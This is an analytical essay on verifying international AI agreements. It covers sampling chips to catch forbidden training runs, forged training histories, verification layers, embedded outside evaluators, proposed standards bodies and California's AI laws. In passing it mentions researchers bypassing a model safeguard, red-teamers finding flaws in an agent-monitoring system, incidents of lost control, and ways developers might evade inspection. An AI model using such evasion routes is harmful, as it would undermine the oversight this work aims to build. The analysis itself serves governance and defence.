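A snapshot from one chip is enough to expose a forbidden run, so the inspector can check a sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a month-long forbidden run. Each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so about 95% of the 4,000 will have taken at least one during the run. A chip picked at random then has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence (4% × 95%), and the chance that none of *n* chips holds any is 0.962 to the power *n*.

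| Chips examined that month | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 60 | 90% |
| 120 | 99% |

The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With 400 chips, the same run would take ten months. An inspector who examined 60 chips a month would check 600 in that time and still have about a 90% chance of catching the developer.

Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. With ten million chips, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Larger runs use more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections.

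The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit proves nothing. It also holds only if the chips can log snapshots and the register is complete.

### Forged histories

The developer may try to falsify the history of its training run. It could claim, for instance, that the weights in a snapshot were just the random numbers from which training starts. Shavit would prevent this by making developers generate the starting weights from a short seed that the inspector can check. Developers might also have to commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't know which weights the chips will log. Committing to data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use a lot, because the model produces much of its own data during training.

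Which stretches get rerun also matters. If a developer has faked 50 stretches out of 1,000, rerunning 60 at random will hit at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the developer needed to fake only one, the chance of hitting it is 6%.

Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method of checking training histories, and that method assumed a much weaker opponent than a state willing to use twice the original computing power to forge one. Shavit left detecting forgeries reliably as an open problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the main tasks for researchers.

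### What later work changed

Shavit covers only training. Baker and colleagues extend the checks to the large-scale use of finished models, so that rivals could also verify a rule such as "test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before wide release". They also avoid relying only on the chips' own logs, because a state might distrust the company that made the chips, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

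In this framework, an inspector has to establish four things: that the developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheat will break whichever of these conditions is hardest to check. If inspectors would spot a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre.

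*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions: developers can train a large model across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power a given ability requires, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. It still concludes that states, which cannot yet verify rules on data centres, could do so after about five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even then, because few armed forces would let a rival examine the software in their weapons.

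One proposal keeps Shavit's commitments but moves the checking to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Special hardware at each developer's site would record commitments to its computations, and the developer would later bring the data to the neutral site for testing. Testing there can also protect the inspector's secrets. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

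### The other routes compared

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that use people. The table also includes satellite images, which they regard as a supplement.

| Route | What it can show | What the parties must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | What each chip ran | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | On sale, but probably not safe against a great power |
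| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The taps, and the computers that analyse the data | Needs research and manufacture |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The sensors, and the computers that analyse the data | Needs research and manufacture |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any breach | That insiders can report safely | Could start soon |
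| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't match | That staff can't all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| Intelligence | Almost any breach | The agency that reports it | Possible without the other side's consent |
| Satellite images | Where large sites are, but not what they compute | The analysts | Possible without the other side's consent |

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, since a small, loyal team at a secret site could escape several layers at once.

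The number of people involved matters most for whistleblowing. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87%, compared with 18% if 20 people know. A state could also choose those 20 for their loyalty and threaten their families, so Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

Security features on chips are the furthest along of the hardware routes. Confidential computing, which several chip makers offer, lets a chip run an agreed program on data that neither the chip's operator nor the program's author can see in full. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit, inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks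 developers and regulators could use this method widely now for commercial models. But companies designed confidential computing for ordinary customers, and he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The demonstration shows that the software can keep two sets of secrets apart. But the partners wanted it to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the software would perform if a developer tried to cheat.

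### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

While the hardware matures, companies can give outsiders access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

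The independent evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. For similar reasons, the METR team works in isolation even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

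CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers.

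| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks.

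OpenAI seems to have moved more slowly. The closest thing in METR's list of publications up to early November is a three-week exercise that METR reported on 22 October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR ran a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before either company made its pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside evaluation.

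A rival has more reason to trust an evaluator's approval if the evaluator has withheld it before. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The section relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. A competitor reading only that section could not easily have known how weak the evidence was.

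One evaluator can also assess several rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. Each company could then learn something about the others' risks from METR without seeing their models.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that some things will go unreviewed. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get bigger teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Regulators also choose the bank examiners,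 whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

Employee-level access works well for finding careless practices and weak arguments, but much less well for proving that a company has no secret training run, because the company could hide one from most of its employees too. METR is also an American non-profit, and the Chinese government would probably want more than METR's word that an American developer had kept to a limit.

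### Chips that are not on the register

All the sampling calculations depend on knowing where the chips are. If the developer in the example runs its 4,000 chips at an undeclared site, an inspector will find nothing, whether they examine 60 registered chips or 6,000.

Shavit proposes counting chips at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Governments could monitor those plants and follow each chip from holder to holder, so that the last recorded holder would have to account for any that went missing. They could detect new plants by tracking sales of specialised chipmaking machines.

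This scheme would do little about chips already sold. Shavit put their number in the hundreds of thousands in 2023. Many lack the security features the scheme needs, and governments may not be able to find them all. Such chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. That minimum should fall as old chips wear out or become obsolete, but only if new ones are registered. A rival that makes its own advanced chips would have to let foreigners monitor its factories, which would be a large concession.

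If developers can train AI models efficiently across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as the largest ones. This would make the system more intrusive and expensive.

### Training that needs fewer chips every year

Chips get faster and algorithms get more efficient, so each year a developer can train an equally capable model with less hardware. If the number of chips needed halves every year, a training run that takes 4,000 chips today would take 250 in four years. To keep a 90% chance of catching it, the inspector would have to examine about 970 chips a month instead of 60. Eventually the run would be too small to distinguish from ordinary business computing.

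Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a particular ability forever. They think it should focus on the newest and largest models, so that governments and companies can learn what these models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Limiting chip production could give states more time, but it would be costly. On this view, a limit on training that rivals can verify gives them time to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could be ready within a few years, but nobody can say how long it will take to learn to control much more capable models.

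A violation is also hard to undo. Once a developer has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run them on far less hardware than training required. An inspector who discovers the run a month after it ends may be able to justify a penalty, but can't be sure of recovering every copy. Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously, which would catch many runs before they finished. The lower threshold would also bring more harmless projects under inspection.

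### Checks that give away secrets

A system that lets rivals detect cheating may also help them steal secrets. Inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it uses and how its owner protects it. A network tap intercepts the data a spy would want. Even a list of data centres could help a rival choose targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

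Limiting what comes out of the trusted computers does a lot to protect the developer's secrets. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence or two, while the weights of a large model take up trillions. But a few well-chosen questions could still reveal a valuable method. The developer will therefore want to read the tests before they run, and the inspector will want to keep them secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The two sides could agree on a program that restricts the kinds of questions the tests may include, while keeping the exact questions hidden.

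The hardware might contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets one side steal data or fake a result. Some proposals would also let the chips block forbidden work, giving whoever controlled that function power over a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Attackers also target organisations that employ human evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with staff inside several frontier developers would be a much more attractive target.

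### What rivals could build together

Each side will trust the checking equipment more if it helped to design it, but joint research carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research against four of them. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage.

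They consider verification mechanisms and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and methods for evaluating models. Verification mostly confirms a claim that a developer has already made. A better way to prove how much computing power a run used, for example, does not make the model more capable. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights, mostly record what all the parties already know, so nobody has to reveal much to agree on one.

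Shared infrastructure is more dangerous because people can put it to other uses. A joint computing centre for safety research could also be used to train a harmful model. Evaluation methods can reveal techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and a test of hacking ability may require each side to show what it knows about hacking.

Verification research still carries some risks. Designing a device that attaches to a rival's chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and a partner could plant a backdoor and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the technology in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. That should make sabotage harder, though the xz backdoor got through review in a public project. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that states and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

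These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the study did not try to measure how much each kind of cooperation would help. A government could reasonably accept a higher risk for a project with larger expected benefits. It might also see no need to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the United States might manage without an agreement if it could keep its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights. But this approach would give China no assurance about what American developers were training.

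Amodo's 2026 newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* urges governments to support work on verification technology, and cites nuclear arms control as proof that rivals can cooperate on it. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests, which helped their governments make progress on arms control agreements. But nuclear explosions shake the ground far beyond the test site. An AI training run gives outsiders no comparable signal, so its developer would have to let the measuring equipment into the building.

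## Does a protocol remove the need for a central authority?

A protocol can set out what should happen when an inspector finds a forbidden training run, but somebody still has to act on the finding, for example by fining the developer or shutting down its machines. Of the five jobs of a central authority, companies and states have often managed to share writing and maintaining the rules, but checking compliance and punishing violations have been much harder to share.

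### The case for doing without one

Parties that want an agreement can act without waiting for those that don't. By 1996, UN talks on landmines had stalled because every government taking part had to agree. States that wanted a ban left the talks and quickly produced their own treaty, which they signed at the end of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

A central authority also makes mistakes on a larger scale. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch, because Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The South African news site TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide overnight and needed two weeks of talks to restore them. Anthropic said weaker rival models could do the same things, and complained that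 the talks had no rules, protocol or playbook. If the government was wrong to impose the controls, its mistake affected every user of both models at once.

Several authorities can correct one another. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The US regulator, the FAA, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and it did not ground it until 13 March. If a single world regulator had delayed in the same way, no other regulator could have acted sooner.

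Rivals may also accept a protocol when they would never accept a common superior. The American and Soviet navies kept to shared signals for years while their governments prepared for war with each other. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* to argue that a central body for AI would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation, and that it might be slow to set up and too rigid to adapt.

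### The case against

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also find advantages in centralisation. One body has more political weight than a dozen small ones, and it saves governments from sending experts to many separate sets of meetings. Without it, companies and states face a growing number of overlapping rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google's charity arm, cites one collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and another of more than 200 American state and federal laws. It reports that firms are unsure which rules to follow and which auditors to hire.

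A firm can exploit this confusion through forum shopping, which means choosing the venue with the most convenient rules. A developer that picked California's definition of an AI incident could have left out all four incidents compared earlier, including the attack on Hugging Face. But forum shopping was useful for the states that left the landmine talks, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp count it as a benefit in some cases.

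Gaps in the rules matter more when any one party can cause the catastrophe. Suppose a central body has a 10% chance of setting a dangerously weak rule. If ten developers each write their own rule, with the same independent chance of error, there is a 65% chance that at least one rule is too weak. Separate rules may still be better for ordinary accidents, where one mistake affects one company, but one mistake could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

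Under a protocol, also, only the other parties can punish defection, and they may have little to withhold. In the ten-developer example, a developer gains 5 by dropping the safety restraint. If membership of a voluntary body is worth 3 to that developer, the threat of expulsion won't stop it from defecting.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for some time and wanted people to watch whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or failing. That still seems the right test, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

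### Steering without commanding

Public bodies can influence companies without the power to give them orders. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) calls this orchestration. A public body finds willing intermediaries, such as industry groups or non-profits, and supports them with money, expertise, publicity or approval. The intermediaries then work with the companies. For example, the UN's environment programme helped set up the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body whose standards many companies use for their environmental reports.

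Abbott and Snidal argue that the work should be shared because effective regulation requires independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to operate, and no single kind of organisation has all four. Frontier developers have expertise but lack independence, while governments are more representative but often can't test a model as well as its developer can. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the government institutes that test AI models are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and official standing and can bring the parties together.

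Orchestration depends on willing partners, so it works poorly against a company that stands to gain by refusing. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, makes this objection to voluntary AI standards. According to TechCentral, he said international bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties. Without penalties, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

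FATF sets standards against money laundering but has no legal power over any country. Its members write the standards and review one another's compliance. When a country falls far short, FATF puts it on a public list, and dozens of governments have their banks treat business with that country as risky. An AI body could work in a similar way if governments told cloud providers or public buyers to turn away developers on its list. There would be no authority above the states, but the system would still depend heavily on each state's authority at home.

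### Five positions in 2026

The main American proposals differ most on who would check compliance and punish violations. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

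Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The company has since shown members of Congress a draft bill, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

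ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would leave safety to each company and rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, whether a public or a private body is in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. On 3 December the administration and the signatories set deadlines for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models out of systems they should not enter. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent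 committee of its board review its compliance.

| Position | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body | The same body | Nobody at first; later the US government, by closing its market |
| Amodei | Congress and a federal agency | Developers, outside evaluators and the government | The government, by blocking releases |
| Zuckerberg | Each company | Each company | Courts and customers, after the fact |
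| Sanders | States, by international agreement | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord | Each company | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Nobody |

The accord lets each company write its own standards, which makes it less surprising that Meta signed. It is close to Zuckerberg's position, but adds an auditor and a schedule. The accord still seems to have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when agreeing to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and internal systems. But OpenAI had already promised this kind of access in September, before it signed, so the accord can't be the only reason for the agreement.

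Holding companies individually responsible relies on courts more than supporters of that approach tend to say. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general counts as about 80 incidents of lost control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI. Courts are also a central authority, and they usually act after the harm. A court might order a company to stop something dangerous, but judges would first need evidence, most of which the company holds.

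Amodei's agency could act before the harm, but it would need to show that the danger was imminent. None of the year's known break-ins came close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A regulator would therefore have to predict a kind of disaster nobody has seen, and the developer could argue that the prediction was wrong. Sanders's rules would cover the most parties and take the longest. States cannot yet verify many of the limits such rules might contain.

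### Where the Standards Authority for Frontier AI stands

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a version of Hassabis's standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Their talks began before Amodei publicly called in September for a slower pace, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

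SAFA is best treated as a plan, though accounts differ on whether it already exists. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI said in September it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. Hassabis called it "our proposal". Neither statement announced a launch, and none of the three companies seems to have announced one by 4 December 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

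The same report says SAFA would have no government oversight, which is a large change from what Hassabis proposed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

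SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre, or what its membership rules would be.

The comparison with FINRA fails if SAFA has no government backing. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to it. Without such a law, a developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave.

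The nuclear industry is a better example for supporters of self-regulation. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cut American support for nuclear power to 46%, from 69% two years earlier. All the operators suffered for one plant's failure, and in December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. An accident at one AI company could likewise hurt the others, so they have some reason to police the most careless among them.

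But INPO always worked alongside a government regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how managers at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, did little about INPO's repeated criticism. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's pressure on the owner then had much more effect. INPO's private inspectors could use their expertise and their standing with other operators, but they benefited a good deal from a regulator that could close a plant.

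### Would the rules protect the largest firms?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes a similar charge in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

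A standard can favour large firms without anyone intending it. Suppose each review costs $10 million in staff time and computing. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on a review, while one with $100 million would spend 10%.

In reply, Hassabis proposes exempting start-ups and academic systems and testing only frontier models. This protects the smallest firms well, but somebody must define the frontier, and a company just above the line bears the full burden of testing. SAFA's planners expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments, though they might include them later if their models became stronger. Those developers might then have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

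The founders could answer more of the criticism by giving some board seats to smaller developers and to organisations that use AI but don't sell it. Independent directors would help too, provided the founders couldn't choose all of them. Critics fear a board like the Agentic AI Foundation's, where eight large companies hold nearly all the seats.

The way the checks are paid for creates another conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. A standards body could reduce the problem by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself, so no evaluator would have to please a particular client.

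### Could competition law stop them?

Competition law treats an agreement on how to test models differently from an agreement to train fewer of them. Under American law, rivals may usually set a technical standard together if its benefits outweigh any harm to competition. An agreement to produce less is far harder to defend, even with a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids led to unsafe work, but the court did not accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

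Standards bodies can also break the law if members use them against a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a fire-safety code that many American governments adopted as law. They said plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote at its meeting. The proposal to approve plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable, even though the association was private and its code became binding only when governments adopted it.

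Agreeing on incident report formats, shared tests and auditor qualifications probably carries little risk under competition law if the process is open and the developers don't discuss prices or product plans. A joint pause in training is riskier, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. The developers could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, or ask Congress for an exemption. If a law imposed the pause, they would not need to make an agreement with each other. Competition law therefore makes a public authority most necessary for measures like a pause, which voluntary protocols are already worst at sustaining.

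### China and the states outside the room

Hassabis wants his tests to cover frontier models from any country, but doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Closing the US market would pressure companies that sell there, but would do little about open weights, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, so he disagrees with the approach as well as with basing it in the US.

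American developers can reasonably complain that a rule that applied only to them would help their Chinese rivals. A 30-day review before every release would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. But developers could keep improving their models during the review, so the complaint is stronger against a limit on training.

Starting with allies is one way around the problem. The 2024 study of AI safety institutes compares three possible groups for setting international standards: the allied governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, a group built around the United States and China, and a body open to all. The allies could probably agree fastest, but they would leave out China, the second-largest producer of frontier models. A group built around the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers but exclude almost everyone their mistakes would harm.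 If the allies published their tests and let any government's institute run them, Chinese developers could use the tests without accepting American supervision.

States that buy AI but do not build it have a different complaint. TechCentral objects that Hassabis's plan gives neither South Africa nor any other African government a say in which models reach its market. Smaller states could gain influence by acting together, as ports did with oil tankers. Nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations, and Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The coalition will have little leverage over developers unless its members are prepared to refuse models that have not passed an independent evaluation.

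### How California turned promises into law

A voluntary protocol can also become law after companies have tried it. Global Privacy Control became effective this way when California required businesses to obey the signal, and the state is now doing something similar with AI safety policies.

In 2024, leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing severe risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, and the state adopted its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into ones the public can monitor and enforce.

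| Stage | Who writes the safety rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul promises, 2024 | Each company | Mostly the company | Nobody |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each company | No routine outside check | The state attorney general |
| Auditor laws, September 2026 | Each company | Auditors, if a company hires them | The state attorney general |
| Recommendations of November 2026 | The state | Independent testers, at every stage | The state, including by emergency shutdown |

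SB 53 lets the state punish a company that breaks its own framework, but the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They see SB 53 as a way to avoid the risks of writing rules too early, which may entrench bad policy, or too late, which may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies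 design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which the government can use to write better rules later.

Singer and colleagues also say California needs stronger evaluators and must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. These are large gaps in a scheme meant to produce evidence. SB 53 probably didn't require a report on the best-known break-ins of its first year, so the state could have learned more from a voluntary scheme with a broader definition of an incident.

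California has since set rules for the auditors who check AI developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that one of two laws signed in September will require auditors to register from 2029, and the other creates an optional state credential. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. Developers still don't have to commission an audit, but an audit may reduce their liability if their AI does harm. The governor later ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

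On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set the baseline rules itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this was law in early December, and the legislature was due back on the 7th. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to override it and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

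California could move this fast partly because the companies had already written policies, hired evaluators and argued over definitions. Other governments can reuse that work. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Faveri and colleagues point out that countries can make their rules compatible by writing the same standard into their laws. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a new foundation, Appia, that plans to turn existing standards into criteria outside assessors can check.

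The voluntary stage can also give governments a reason to delay the law. Wheeler warns that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something", and a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum expressed a similar doubt about SAFA. Setting a date for the reviews to become compulsory would help. For example, Hassabis's voluntary reviews could become compulsory after a year unless legislators decided otherwise. Companies would then help improve the tests knowing that they would soon have to pass them.

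California's route also depends on a legislature and courts, and the United States and China have no shared equivalent. Each country could write the same test into its own law and enforce it at home, but each would then have to decide how much to trust the other's enforcement.
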